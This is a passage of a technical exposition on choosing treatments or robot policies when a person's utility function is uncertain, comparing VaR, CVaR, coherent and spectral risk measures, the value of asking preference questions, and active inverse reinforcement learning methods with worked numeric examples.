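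For the general formula, arrange an option's scores from worst to best as s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃. Let sₖ be the first score at which the running total of these probabilities exceeds 1 − c. This is the option's VaR. Then

CVaR = [p₁s₁ + … + pₖ₋₁sₖ₋₁ + (1 − c − p₁ − … − pₖ₋₁) × sₖ] / (1 − c).

Rockafellar and Uryasev warn that two shortcuts that avoid the splitting lose the mathematical properties that make CVaR useful. The first averages only the scores below the VaR. For the three plans, that covers just the fourth function and gives 10, 0 and 45. The second also includes every score equal to the VaR. It gives 17.5, 46.5 and 49.75, but it covers 20% of the prior for A and B and all of it for C, whose VaR of 50 is also its best score.

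CVaR is also the average of an option's VaR over all confidence levels from c to 100%. Plan B's VaR is 62 from 90% to 95% and 0 above that, so its CVaR at 90% is 31. Because it is an average, CVaR changes gradually with the confidence level. Plan B's VaR drops from 62 to 0 when the level passes 95%, whereas its CVaR has already fallen to 10.3 at 94% and 0 at 95%.

Maximising CVaR selects plan A at confidence levels up to about 46%, B from there to 77%, and C above that. The percentile criterion (VaR) doesn't switch to C until 95%. Comparing the two rules at the same level therefore makes CVaR look more cautious than it has to be. If the scores are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation σ, the rules differ only in the confidence level that corresponds to a given degree of caution. For example, CVaR at 90% is about m − 1.75σ, which ranks options as VaR at 96% does.

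### From CVaR to a linear program

Calculating CVaR from the definition requires finding the VaR first, which is awkward when a computer has to search through many options. Rockafellar and Uryasev found a formula that avoids this step. Their papers deal with losses; for utilities, where higher is better, it becomes

CVaR(d, c) = the maximum over y of { y − E[max(0, y − EU(d, u))] / (1 − c) },

where E denotes the average over the prior. The expression max(0, y − EU(d, u)) is the option's *shortfall*, the amount by which it misses a target y under the utility function u.

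This works because raising y by a tiny amount ε increases the first term by ε, but also increases the shortfall by ε under every function whose score is below y. The penalty therefore grows by ε × P(score < y) / (1 − c). Raising y increases the total as long as the probability of a score below y is less than 1 − c and decreases it once that probability is greater, so the total stops increasing at the option's VaR.

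Now let q be the total probability of the scores below the VaR, and T the sum of those scores, each multiplied by its probability. At y = VaR, the expression in braces is

VaR − (q × VaR − T) / (1 − c) = [T + (1 − c − q) × VaR] / (1 − c),

which matches the definition, including the split. For plan A at 90%, the expression is 10 at y = 10, then 15 at y = 20, and −45 at y = 80. The maximum is 15, and it occurs at the VaR of 20.

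The formula is especially useful when scores are linear in the choice. Suppose the adviser may use any lottery over the available plans, with probability xⱼ on plan j, and let sᵢⱼ be plan j's score under utility function i. The lottery's score under function i is then Σⱼ xⱼsᵢⱼ. If the prior consists of a finite sample of functions with probabilities pᵢ, the adviser can choose the lottery and the target y together so as to

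maximise y − Σᵢ pᵢ × max(0, y − Σⱼ xⱼsᵢⱼ) / (1 − c).

Only the "max" inside the sum isn't linear. To remove it, replace each shortfall with a new variable zᵢ, and require that zᵢ ≥ 0 and zᵢ ≥ y − Σⱼ xⱼsᵢⱼ. Because every zᵢ lowers the total, the best solution makes it as small as the two conditions allow, which is exactly the shortfall. The problem is now to

maximise y − Σᵢ pᵢzᵢ / (1 − c),

subject to those conditions, xⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ xⱼ = 1. This is a *linear program*, in which both the goal and the conditions are linear, and standard software solves very large ones. A sample of 2,000 utility functions adds 2,000 ordinary variables, whereas the exact method for VaR would need 2,000 yes-or-no variables.

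For options J and K at 95%, the solution is a fair coin flip between them, with y = 5, no shortfalls and a CVaR of 5. For the three treatment plans at 90%, the solution is plan C alone. Every plan does worst under the fourth utility function and next worst under the third, so no lottery among them hedges the risk.

*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) applies this program to a machine that infers a person's goals from demonstrations, when the true reward function remains uncertain. Here xⱼ describes how much discounted time a policy spends on each action in each state, instead of a lottery over plans, and extra linear conditions ensure that some policy could produce those amounts. The solution also provides a percentile guarantee, because CVaR is never above VaR. For example, a policy with a CVaR of 40 at 95% is worth at least 40 with probability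 95%.

### Coherent measures

In the late 1990s, Philippe Artzner and three co-authors proposed conditions for measures of financial risk and called measures that satisfy them *coherent*. These are the main conditions, restated for scores where higher is better and with Rockafellar's simplifications.

1. *Constants.* An option that scores 50 under every utility function has a value of 50.
2. *Monotonicity.* An option that scores at least as high as another under every function has at least as high a value.
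3. *Concavity.* A lottery between two options is worth at least the average of their values, weighted by the lottery's probabilities.
4. *Positive homogeneity.* Multiplying all scores by the same positive number multiplies the value by that number.

Averaging satisfies all four, as do CVaR and the rule of judging each option by its worst score. VaR fails the third. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the average, which gives the correct VaR for normal distributions, fails the second in general. Suppose one plan scores 0 under every function, while another scores 100 with probability 10% and 0 otherwise. The second plan is never worse, but its average is 10 and its standard deviation is 30, so with a multiplier of 1.28 the formula gives it a value of about −28, below the first plan's 0.

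Artzner and his co-authors wanted the combined risk of two portfolios to be no greater than the sum of their separate risks. This requirement doesn't carry over to choosing a treatment, because an adviser can't add a patient's scores under two alternative treatments the way a bank can add the results of two portfolios it holds. The condition about lotteries still makes sense, because a coin toss between treatments has the average of their scores.

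The fourth condition is more convincing for utilities than for money. Rockafellar reports that critics have questioned it in finance, where a loss 100 times as large may be more than 100 times as bad. With utilities, the unit of the common scale is arbitrary, so a ranking that changed with the unit would be hard to defend.

CVaR needs a better common scale than the earlier rules because it requires both comparable units, as averaging does, and comparable levels, as VaR does. The choice at 90% changes from C to B if we either add 60 to every plan's score under the fourth function or cube every score in the table.

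Every coherent measure amounts to taking the lowest average over some set of priors. For CVaR at 90%, the set contains every prior that gives each utility function at most ten times its original probability, whereas ordinary averaging uses only the original prior. Plan A's average is lowest when the third and fourth functions each have a probability of 50%, which again gives 15. CVaR therefore suits an adviser who fears having badly underestimated the probability of some utility functions.

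The sharp cut at 10% is not essential. *Spectral measures of risk* (Acerbi, 2002) shows that a weighted average of an option's percentiles is coherent if, essentially, the weights never increase from worse scores to better ones. People can therefore choose weights that change gradually to match their own degree of caution. Buchak's risk-weighted rule with r(p) = p³ is such a measure, and it selected plan B. Someone can therefore prefer B without using a threshold or penalising hedging.

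### Trading the average against the tail

CVaR at 90% depends only on the worst tenth of the prior, and few people care about nothing else. Brown and colleagues maximise a weighted sum,

w × average + (1 − w) × CVaR,

where w = 1 is the averaging criterion and w = 0 is pure CVaR. At 90%, the values for the three plans are 15 + 62.5w for A, 31 + 30.3w for B, and 47.5 + 2.25w for C. Plan C is best if w is below about 0.54, and A is best above that. B never wins. It overtakes A only for w below 0.50, and by then C is ahead of both.

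The *efficient frontier* shows why. It is the set of choices that nobody could improve in one respect without making them worse in the other. If the adviser may use lotteries, the frontier is a straight line from plan C to plan A.

| Choice | Average | CVaR at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Plan C | 49.75 | 47.5 |
| C with probability 75%, A with 25% | 56.7 | 39.4 |
| C or A by coin toss | 63.6 | 31.25 |
| C with probability 25%, A with 75% | 70.6 | 23.1 |
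| Plan A | 77.5 | 15 |
| Plan B (not on the frontier) | 61.3 | 31 |

A coin toss between A and C beats plan B on both measures, though only slightly on CVaR. But B is much better than the toss by the percentile criterion, with a VaR of 62 compared with 35.

A clinic might reasonably refuse to choose treatments by coin toss. Plan B would then be a compromise, since neither of the other plans beats it on both measures. No value of w would select it, but a minimum requirement can. Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev (2002), in *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints*, maximise the average return on an investment subject to a limit on CVaR. If the adviser requires a CVaR of at least 30, plan A fails, and B is chosen over C because its average is higher. Krokhmal and colleagues also allow several requirements at different confidence levels. Adding a minimum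 of 5 for CVaR at 99% would exclude plan B, which scores 0 in that part of the prior, and leave plan C.

In another variation, Brown and colleagues measure performance relative to a baseline, such as the demonstrator's behaviour. Applied to treatments, the adviser would subtract the current treatment's score from each plan's score under every utility function before calculating CVaR. Any constant added to a function's scores then cancels out, so the method needs comparable units but not comparable levels. But it can strongly favour the status quo. At 90%, the patient's current treatment ranks first whichever plan it is. With plan A as the baseline, the CVaRs of the differences are 0 for A, −35 for B and −50 for C. With B as the baseline, they are −42 for A, 0 for B and −15 for C. With C as the baseline, they are −32.5 for A, −16.5 for B and 0 for C.

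### Averaging a concave transform

The adviser could instead express caution by applying a concave function v to each score before averaging, so that gains matter less as scores rise. Houlding's axioms allowed for such a function, but he chose a scale that made it unnecessary. The best-known version of this approach is the *smooth ambiguity model*, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji developed in 2005 for people who are unsure which probabilities are correct. Such a person calculates an option's expected utility under each candidate probability distribution, applies v to each result, and averages. The adviser would do the same with candidate utility functions in place of candidate probability distributions.

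With v(s) = −1/(1 + s), for example, the averages are −0.0203 for plan A, −0.0645 for B and −0.0197 for C, so C narrowly beats A. Plan A is as good as a certain score of 48.2, B as good as 14.5 and C as good as 49.7. Plan B does so badly because this function is extremely steep near 0, where B's score under the fourth function lies. The function is also very cautious overall, since under it an even chance of 100 or 20 is only as good as a certain 34. With the milder square root, plan A wins easily.

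Choosing v is difficult, partly because its formula must change if the zero of the common scale moves. Adding 9 to every score under every utility function leaves the differences between the plans unchanged, but the same v would then select plan A. If the scale already reflects the patient's dislike of gambling on their own preferences, as Houlding's does, a concave v would also count that dislike twice.

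Rockafellar discusses a simpler kind of function, made of straight segments that penalise each unit of cost more heavily as the total passes a series of limits. He warns that the effect of the chosen penalties on the results is hard to predict. For the treatment plans, suppose there is one limit, at a score of 50, and a point below it counts five and a half times as much as a point above it. The adviser would then subtract 4.5 times each plan's average shortfall below 50 from its average score, which gives 48.3 for A, 50.1 for B and 48.6 for C, and would choose B. If points below the limit counted five times as much, the adviser would choose A, and if they counted seven times as much, C.

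This penalty resembles the formula for CVaR, which also subtracts a multiple of the average shortfall below a target y. But CVaR uses each option's own VaR as the target, while the penalty uses 50 for every option.

### Which rules keep the sure-thing principle

Because of that moving target, CVaR violates the sure-thing principle. Plans L and M have the same score under the third utility function.

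| Patient's utility function | Probability | Plan L | Plan M |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 20 | 40 |
| Second | 0.05 | 20 | 10 |
| Third | 0.05 | Same as M | Same as L |

If the shared score is 100, the CVaR at 90% is 20 for L and 25 for M, so M wins. If the shared score is 0, it takes up half of the worst 10%, and the CVaRs become 10 and 5, so L wins. The weighted sum reverses in the same way if w is below about 0.22, and in other examples it reverses at larger values of w below 1. These reversals are unsurprising, since both rules are special cases of Buchak's theory, in which she deliberately gives up the principle. For CVaR, her function r(p) is 0 up to the confidence level and then rises in a straight line to 1.

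A concave transform keeps the principle, since a shared score cancels out just as it does in plain averaging.

| Rule | Keeps the sure-thing principle | Never penalises hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Yes | Yes |
| Percentile criterion | No | No |
| Fixed-threshold criterion | Yes | No |
| CVaR | No | Yes |
| Weighted sum of average and CVaR | No | Yes |
| Average of a concave transform | Yes | Yes |

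Like the percentile criterion, CVaR can lead an adviser to turn down free information. When the shared score is 0, the adviser prefers L. If the adviser then learns that the third function is wrong, M's CVaR rises to 24.2, compared with 20 for L. But before hearing the news, the adviser rates a plan to switch to M below a commitment to L. *Dynamic coherent risk measures* adds an axiom that judgements at different times must not contradict one another, and CVaR at a fixed confidence level violates it.

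A concave transform avoids this problem when the information is about which utility function is right. But it has the same problem as Nau's cautious choosers, who wanted to toss the coin again after it had landed. CVaR has this second problem too. Among the rules in the table that never penalise hedging, only averaging avoids both problems.

### Objections to CVaR

CVaR ignores how good the outcomes above its threshold are, whereas VaR ignores how bad the outcomes below it are. If plan A scored 1,000 under the first two utility functions instead of 100 and 80, its CVaR at 90% would still be 15 and plan C would still win. The adviser would give up an 80% chance of an enormous benefit to protect the patient against a 20% chance of losing at most 35 points relative to plan C. Brown and colleagues, who favour CVaR, acknowledge that using it alone can produce absurdly timid behaviour, such as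 a self-driving car never merging onto a busy highway. This is a strong reason to give the average at least some weight.

The more practical worry is that CVaR relies on exact scores in the part of the prior the adviser knows least about. The fourth function has a probability of 5% but makes up half of the worst 10%. An error of 10 points in a plan's score under it changes that plan's CVaR by 5 points and its average by half a point, and often leaves its VaR unchanged. The probabilities matter just as much. If the fourth function had a probability of 2% and the third 18%, plan B's CVaR would be 49.6 and plan C's 49.0, so CVaR would favor B. In a database of 51 patients, the difference between 2% and 5% is one or two people. Estimates of the tail are often wrong by that much, and using a different formula can't make up for the missing data.

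VaR avoids the first of these errors by ignoring how bad the tail is, which is sometimes justified. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) recommends it for problems with a clear state of failure, such as a robot hitting an obstacle. If options J and K were such a case, with every score below 10 equally unacceptable, the coin toss would raise the probability of failure from 4% to 8% with no benefit, so rejecting it would be correct. The hedge is valuable only if a score of 5 is better than a score of 0.

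Even then, the natural rule is to minimise the probability of failure, which is the fixed-threshold criterion. The percentile criterion is more suitable when the adviser has to set the level itself. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz give the example of a relief agency that wants the smallest budget that will cover its expected costs with a required probability. VaR directly gives the agency the figure to request from its donors. It would still be a poor basis for choosing between two relief strategies if one of them left far more people without food on the rare occasions when the budget ran out.

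## Asking about preferences before choosing

An adviser who doesn't know what a patient values can often ask. Questions take time and tire the patient, so the adviser has to decide which ones are worth asking and when to stop. Information that takes no time or effort to get never hurts under the averaging criterion, but the percentile criterion can lead an adviser to refuse it, as with plans D and E.

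### The value of a question

The *value of a question* is the expected improvement in the choice that its answer allows. For a question q under the averaging criterion,

value(q) = Σᵣ Pr(r) × max EEU(d | r) − max EEU(d),

where r runs over the possible answers, each maximum is over the options d, and EEU(d | r) is the option's average utility after the adviser has updated the prior on the answer r.

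Suppose the adviser can ask the patient one question, and the answer shows whether the right utility function is one of the first two or one of the last two.

| Answer | Probability | Updated prior | Average of A, B, C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First or second function | 0.80 | 0.625 and 0.375 | 92.5, 65, 50 | A |
| Third or fourth function | 0.20 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 17.5, 46.5, 48.75 | C |

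The average utility is now 0.80 × 92.5 + 0.20 × 48.75 = 83.75. Without the question it was 77.5, so the question adds 6.25 points. Learning the exact function would raise the average to 85.55. That improvement of 8.05 points equals plan A's average regret and is the most that any series of questions about the patient's values can add.

A question can remove a lot of uncertainty and still be worth little. If the adviser asks only whether the first function is right, "yes" and "no" are equally likely, so in information-theoretic terms the question is as informative as a yes-or-no question can be. But a "yes" leaves the choice at plan A, and a "no" moves it to plan B, which then averages only 57.6 against 55 for A. The question therefore raises the average utility by just 1.3 points, to 78.8.

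Under averaging, the value of a free question is never negative. Let d* be the best option before asking. Since d* is still available after every answer, the best option at that point is at least as good. Therefore

Σᵣ Pr(r) × max EEU(d | r) ≥ Σᵣ Pr(r) × EEU(d* | r) = EEU(d*).

The last step holds because the updated distributions, weighted by the probabilities of the answers, average to the original prior. If d* stays best whatever the answer, the value of asking is zero. The proof also covers unreliable answers, as long as the adviser allows for the error rate when updating. It doesn't cover questions that change what the patient wants.

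If a question has a cost, the adviser should compare its value and cost in the same units. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* contrasts two ways to do this when the cost is in money. The first measures the increase in expected utility, as above. The second is the *buying price*, the most the chooser would pay for the information. When outcomes are amounts of money, the two measures are certain to rank sources of information in the same order only if the utility function is linear or exponential. The engineer Ali Abbas, quoted in USC Viterbi's *Your Company Could be Buying the Wrong Information* (2026), thinks most people use the first measure, partly because it is simpler.

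### When a free question looks harmful

An adviser who uses the percentile criterion at 90% confidence would also choose A or C after hearing the answer. If one of the first two functions is right, the VaRs of A, B and C are 80, 65 and 50, so the adviser would choose A. If one of the last two is right, they are 10, 0 and 45, so the adviser would choose C. But before asking, the adviser can compare whole plans of action.

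| Plan of action | First | Second | Third | Fourth | VaR at 90% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose B without asking | 65 | 65 | 62 | 0 | 62 | 61.3 |
| Ask, then choose A or C | 100 | 80 | 50 | 45 | 50 | 83.75 |
| Ask, then choose A or B | 100 | 80 | 62 | 0 | 62 | 83.3 |

Asking seems to lower the guaranteed level from 62 to 50. The plan "A or B" would keep it at 62, but the adviser won't follow that plan after the second answer. Before the adviser asks, the fourth function has a probability of 5%, which is within the permitted 10% chance of falling short, so B's score of 0 under that function doesn't matter. After the second answer, the function's probability is 25%, which is above the limit, so the criterion selects C.

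This reversal, which also occurred with plans D and E, is an example of *dynamic inconsistency*. *Time-inconsistency of VaR and time-consistent alternatives* (Cheridito and Stadje, 2009) shows that VaR can lead to it in finance.

One response is to commit to "A or B" before asking. This plan scores at least as high as B under every function, so it is clearly better than choosing B without asking. But if the patient gives the second answer, the adviser must recommend B despite believing there is a one-in-four chance that it is worth 0 to the patient, when C is certain to be worth at least 45. A colleague who first meets the patient at this point, with the same information, would recommend C by the same criterion. It is hard to see why the right treatment should depend on which adviser was there when the patient answered.

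An adviser who can't make a binding commitment could instead plan ahead. This adviser expects to choose C after the second answer, compares 50 with 62, and chooses B without asking. This is consistent, but it lowers the average utility by more than 22 points. The adviser would also give up 11 points under every utility function to avoid learning what the patient wants. The approach also fails if the patient volunteers the information.

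The remaining response is to reject the criterion. Averaging avoids the reversal but needs comparable units. The fixed-threshold criterion is a form of averaging, so it avoids the reversal too. With a required score of 62, the adviser can plan to choose A after the first answer and B after the second. The adviser will still want B when the time comes, because neither of the other plans can then reach 62. For investments with several stages, *Time Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* similarly recommends a measure based on a preset target. But the adviser must decide in advance which score is good enough, and the plan still includes the one-in-four chance of a 0 after the second answer.

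Cheridito and Stadje propose a repair that keeps VaR. The adviser calculates the VaR after each possible answer, then takes the VaR of those results. The plan "A or C" gives 80 with probability 80% and 45 otherwise, so its combined value at 90% is 45. The plan "A or B" gives 80 or 0, so its combined value is 0, and the adviser no longer makes a plan that they will later abandon. This removes the inconsistency once the adviser is sure to hear the answer. But choosing B without asking still has a VaR of 62, so the repair gives the adviser an even stronger reason not to ask.

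Operations researchers met a related problem in *chance-constrained programming*, which looks for the best plan that meets a requirement with a given probability. Blau's *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (1974) gave an example in which information has negative value and perfect information is worse than partial information. To see how this can happen, suppose a relief agency needs 100 in a normal year and 1,000 in a bad one, and 8% of years are bad. It wants the smallest budget that is enough with 90% probability. Without a forecast, it budgets 100. With a perfect forecast, it would budget 1,000 in every bad year, for an average of 172. With a forecast that detects half of the bad years and gives no false alarms, it would average 136.

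The apparent costs of the two forecasts to the agency, 72 and 36, leave out the benefit of the extra spending, which pays for relief that people would otherwise have gone without. Similarly, VaR does not reflect the improvement when the adviser raises the patient's score under the fourth function from 0 to 45.

Charnes and Cooper (1975) replied that Blau had only sketched the broader objections he drew from his example. Nau's later note, *Blau's Dilemma Revisited (A Note)*, uses a numerical example to show how difficult it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming. If the adviser cares about the size of a shortfall, it seems sensible to count that size when comparing plans rather than avoid the information.

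### Choosing questions for prenatal testing

Chajewska and colleagues designed an interview based on the value of each question. Their program starts with a prior, which can be a mixture of bell curves (Gaussian distributions), estimated from earlier patients. It then repeats these steps.

1. Find the best strategy for the mean utility function.
2. Estimate the strategy's average regret by drawing utility functions from the current distribution and finding the best strategy for each.
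3. If the average regret is below a preset limit, stop and recommend the strategy.
4. Otherwise, ask the standard-gamble question with the highest value.
5. Update the distribution with the answer.

The program asks the patient only whether the utility of an outcome is above or below one probability p, rather than varying p until the patient is indifferent. Its next question is often about a different outcome.

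The program could ask about any p between 0 and 1, but Chajewska and colleagues prove that it needs to consider only values at which two strategies are equally good. Suppose an operation has a known utility of 0.6 for a patient, while the utility of living with their condition is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Without a question, the operation is better, because living with the condition averages 0.5. If the program asks whether the condition's utility is above 0.6, there is a 40% chance of a "yes", which would raise the condition's average utility to 0.8. Asking therefore raises the patient's expected utility by 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.08. Asking about 0.4 would raise it by only 0.06.

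An answer cuts off part of a bell curve, so the updated distribution is no longer a bell curve. The program approximates it with a new bell curve to find the next question quickly. It uses this approximation only to choose questions, and estimates the average regret from the correct distribution.

The program also looks just one question ahead, since considering every possible future series of questions would take too long.

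Chajewska and colleagues tested the method on the 51 women in their database, whose utility functions came from an earlier study. They divided the women into five groups, estimated the prior from four groups and tested the program on the fifth, repeating the test for every possible age of the mother. Because they had so little data, they used a separate bell curve for each outcome's utility instead of a mixture, and ignored correlations between utilities.

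| | Looser limit on average regret | Stricter limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions, by mother's age | 2.3 to 3.9 | 5.9 to 9.0 |
| Largest number of questions | 16 | 16 |
| Average loss of utility, by mother's age | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.001 to 0.015 |
| Largest loss of utility | 0.28 | 0.087 |

These are few questions for a model with 108 outcomes. The program usually overestimated the remaining loss, so it tended to stop late. Its questions were also fairly easy. People answer more reliably when p is far from their point of indifference, and p differed from the woman's actual utility by an average of 0.41 in the first question and 0.21 in the second.

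The program took its answers from utilities already on record, so it presumably never had to handle contradictory answers, as it might in a real interview. The largest loss under the looser limit was 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a small average regret doesn't rule out a large loss for an individual patient.

### Planning several questions ahead

A program that looks only one question ahead can ask nothing when it should ask several questions. Boutilier gives an example with six outcomes arranged in a circle. The user likes two neighbouring outcomes, with utilities between 0.9 and 1, and dislikes the other four, with utilities between 0 and 0.1. Each of the six neighbouring pairs is equally likely to be the one the user likes. Six options each give a 50% chance of each outcome in a neighbouring pair. A seventh option guarantees a separate outcome with a utility between 0.7 and 0.8.

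The safe option averages 0.75, while each of the others averages 0.35. Suppose the adviser asks about one of the six outcomes and learns that the user likes it. Two pairs remain possible, and the best gamble now averages (0.95 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.725, which is still below 0.75. If the user dislikes the outcome, the safe option is also still best. No single question can change the choice, so each has a value of zero on its own. But if the user likes the first outcome, a second question can identify the pair, and the right gamble then averages 0.95. The user has a one-in-three chance of liking the first outcome, so planning both questions together raises the average by about 0.067. Boutilier deducts 0.02 for each question. The second question is needed only one time in three, so the average deduction is about 0.027 and the plan is worthwhile.

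His sequential formulation treats the interview as a series of decisions. At each point, the adviser can choose an option or ask another question. The value of having the current distribution P is

V(P) = max { max EEU(d), max [ −cost(q) + γ × Σᵣ Pr(r) × V(Pᵣ) ] },

where the first inner maximum is over options, the second is over questions, Pᵣ is the updated distribution after answer r, and γ is the discount factor. Because V appears on both sides, the value of a question includes the value of any later questions it makes useful. The adviser stops when choosing now is at least as good as every way of continuing.

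Solving this equation exactly is impractical, so Boutilier approximated V with quadratic functions that the computer fits before questioning any user. For a problem with four outcomes, the fitting took a little over three hours. The program could then select each question in a few hundredths of a second. In the circular example, it found the right option after two questions in one sample interview and after three in another. The approximations were crude, and the program often got stuck in loops or asked pointless questions.

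### Asking where the possible loss is greatest

A robot that learns a task from a person is also unsure of a utility function, the person's reward function. In *Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, the robot starts with a prior over reward functions and updates it on demonstrations, assuming that the person is more likely to take better actions. The robot can learn faster by asking for help in particular situations.

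Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method called ActiveVaR. The robot finds the best policy for the most probable reward function. For each situation, it then calculates how much worse this policy might be than the best one under the person's real reward function. The 95% VaR of this loss is the level the loss stays within with 95% probability, so lower is better. The robot asks the person what to do in the situation where this VaR is highest, updates its distribution over reward functions, and repeats until the highest VaR is below a chosen limit.

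In simulated grids of 64 squares, ActiveVaR reduced losses faster than random questions or questions about situations where the person's action was hardest to predict. In a second test, the robot showed a short sequence of actions and the person marked the good and bad parts. A method that maximises information about the reward function needed fewer questions in this test, but took about 866 seconds to choose each one, compared with 0.01 seconds for ActiveVaR. ActiveVaR's advantage over random questions was small where most situations were informative, but in grids with few informative situations, random questioning needed about 3.5 times as many demonstrations to make the worst loss negligible.

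In another experiment, a robot learned where to put a vase on a table with four other objects, or a spoon on a more crowded one. It compared 50 random arrangements and asked about the one with the highest VaR. This produced smaller placement errors than asking about random arrangements. A computer answered the questions according to preset preferences, and the researchers then checked the learned preferences on a real robot.

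ActiveVaR uses VaR to select questions and to decide when to stop asking, but it then chooses the best policy for the most probable reward function. So none of this tests the percentile criterion as a way to choose a policy.

The situation with the greatest possible loss is also not always the best one to ask about. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two decisions in a row. At the first, one action gains 2 and the other loses 2. At the second, one gains 10 and the other loses 10. The robot knows the amounts but not which action is which, and it is equally likely to start at either decision. It can lose more if it starts at the first, because it can then make both mistakes, so ActiveVaR asks about the first decision unless later rewards count for much less. If later rewards count almost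 fully, the answer reduces average regret from about 11 to about 10, while asking about the second decision would reduce it to 1.

Bajgar and colleagues propose asking for the demonstration expected to reveal most about where the robot's current policy is wrong. For each action the robot might take instead, they look for a demonstration that would help determine whether that action is no better than the robot's choice, slightly better, or significantly better. An earlier workshop paper, *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), chose demonstrations by how much they were expected to reveal about the reward function.

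In grids of 100 squares with only two starting points, a version that gives more weight to situations the robot will often visit reached zero regret within 50 questions and clearly beat ActiveVaR. Without that weighting, it did about as well as ActiveVaR. In grids of 64 squares where the robot could start anywhere, ActiveVaR roughly matched the new methods. These results suggest that the flaw shown by the counterexample, though real, may matter little in practice, and Bajgar and colleagues call ActiveVaR a strong option.

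A method that asked where the person's action was hardest to predict did much worse. One grid had a jail square that the robot couldn't leave, so every action there had the same result. The person's choice there was completely unpredictable, so the method asked about that square forever and learned nothing.

### When to stop asking

Chajewska and colleagues stop when the average regret is small. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stop when the probability that the regret is small reaches a required level. Either condition can be met when the other is not.

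Suppose our adviser will accept a regret of 10. Plan A's average regret is 8.05 before any questions, so under the first rule the adviser can stop immediately. But there is a 20% chance that the regret is 35 or more, so under a rule that requires 95% confidence the adviser must continue. Conversely, suppose an option has a 96% chance of no regret and a 4% chance of a regret of 100, and the adviser will accept only 3. The average regret is 4, so under the first rule the adviser must ask another question. Under the second, the adviser can stop because a 96% chance of no regret is enough, however large the regret in the other 4% of cases.

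A strict enough limit on the average regret also limits the probability of a large regret. If the average is at most (1 − c) × ε, the regret can exceed ε with probability at most 1 − c, since otherwise those cases alone would push the average above the limit. For example, an average of 0.5 guarantees that the regret is at most 10 with at least 95% probability. A probability guarantee limits the average only if the regret has a maximum. If the regret can't exceed 100 and is at most 10 with 95% probability, the average can still be as high as 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 100 = 14.5.

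The average has another advantage when asking questions reduces utility. Average regret equals the value of learning the exact utility function, so an adviser who averages should stop asking once it is below the smallest loss in utility that any question would cause. A confidence level can't be compared with that loss in this way. But average regret can stay high because no available question would reduce it, so Boutilier compares the loss from continuing with what further questions can achieve.

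For a robot that will work near people, knowing how likely it is to perform acceptably may be more useful than knowing its average performance. Trinh and colleagues express regret as a share of the difference between the best policy and a random one, so that users can set a limit as a percentage. Like the max-mean formula for a common scale, which it resembles, this assumes that a given percentage is equally serious under every reward function. They also allow for sampling error in the VaR. With 100 sampled reward functions, the usual estimate of the 95% VaR is the 95th smallest regret, but to be 95% sure of not underestimating it, the robot has to use the 99th smallest.

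In simulations, this rule was correct in nearly every case about whether a policy was good enough. In the two simpler environments, it needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than a rule that checks the policy against demonstrations set aside for testing. Using ActiveVaR's method to choose where to ask reduced the share of situations the robot needed to see by about a further 13%.

Eleven people then taught simulated robots. In the grid task, the confidence rule stopped once people had given demonstrations in 22% of the situations, compared with 64% for the rule that sets demonstrations aside and 45% for one that stops when the policy no longer changes. People rated the confidence rule's policies slightly higher, but the differences weren't statistically significant. Trinh and colleagues didn't compare their rule with one based on average regret, so the results support estimating regret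 before stopping but don't show that a confidence level works better than an average.

Bajgar and colleagues use the same kind of target and prove an upper bound on the expected number of demonstrations needed to reach it. The bound is far too high to use for planning. It exceeds a trillion demonstrations for a grid of 100 squares with four actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and the accuracy their method reached within 50 questions.

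A method can also decide when to stop asking questions without calculating regret. Bose and colleagues' preference questionnaire has a fixed length of five questions. *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models* (Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues, 2024) avoids a prior because Bayesian updating can be too slow for a live conversation. Its method counts how many of the user's answers each candidate utility function contradicts, keeps the candidates with the fewest or nearly the fewest contradictions, and stops when the same option is best under all of them. If users answer wrongly one time in ten, a wrong candidate that disagrees with the right one on ten questions will have, on average, eight more contradictions. The rule works well for finding the user's favourite option, but it doesn't account for how much the user would lose if a discarded candidate were right.

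## When the prior may be wrong

All the criteria that use probabilities take the adviser's prior as given. But the prior may come from a few dozen earlier patients, from demographic data or from a guess, so the adviser needs to know how much an error in it could change the choice.

### How errors reach each criterion

Suppose the fourth utility function, under which plan B scores 0, really has a probability of 11% instead of 5%, and the first has 44% instead of 50%.

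| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, original prior | 77.5 | 61.3 | 49.75 | A |
| Average, corrected prior | 72.1 | 57.4 | 49.45 | A |
| VaR at 90%, original prior | 20 | 62 | 50 | B |
| VaR at 90%, corrected prior | 10 | 0 | 45 | C |
| CVaR at 90%, original prior | 15 | 31 | 47.5 | C |
| CVaR at 90%, corrected prior | 10 | 0 | 45 | C |

Plan B's average falls by only 3.9 points, because the correction moves 6% of the probability and lowers B's score by 65 points on that share. Its VaR falls from 62 to 0, because the probability of scoring below 62 is now 11%, just over the permitted 10%. An adviser who relied on the original prior would have told the patient that B had a 95% chance of being worth at least 62 to them, when the true figure is 89%.

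If the extra probability for the fourth function always comes from the first, B's VaR stays at 62 until the fourth function reaches 10%, then drops all at once. Over the same range, B's CVaR, its average over the worst 10% of the prior, falls steadily by 6.2 points for each percentage point the fourth function gains. Averaging selects plan A until the fourth function's probability reaches about 38%.

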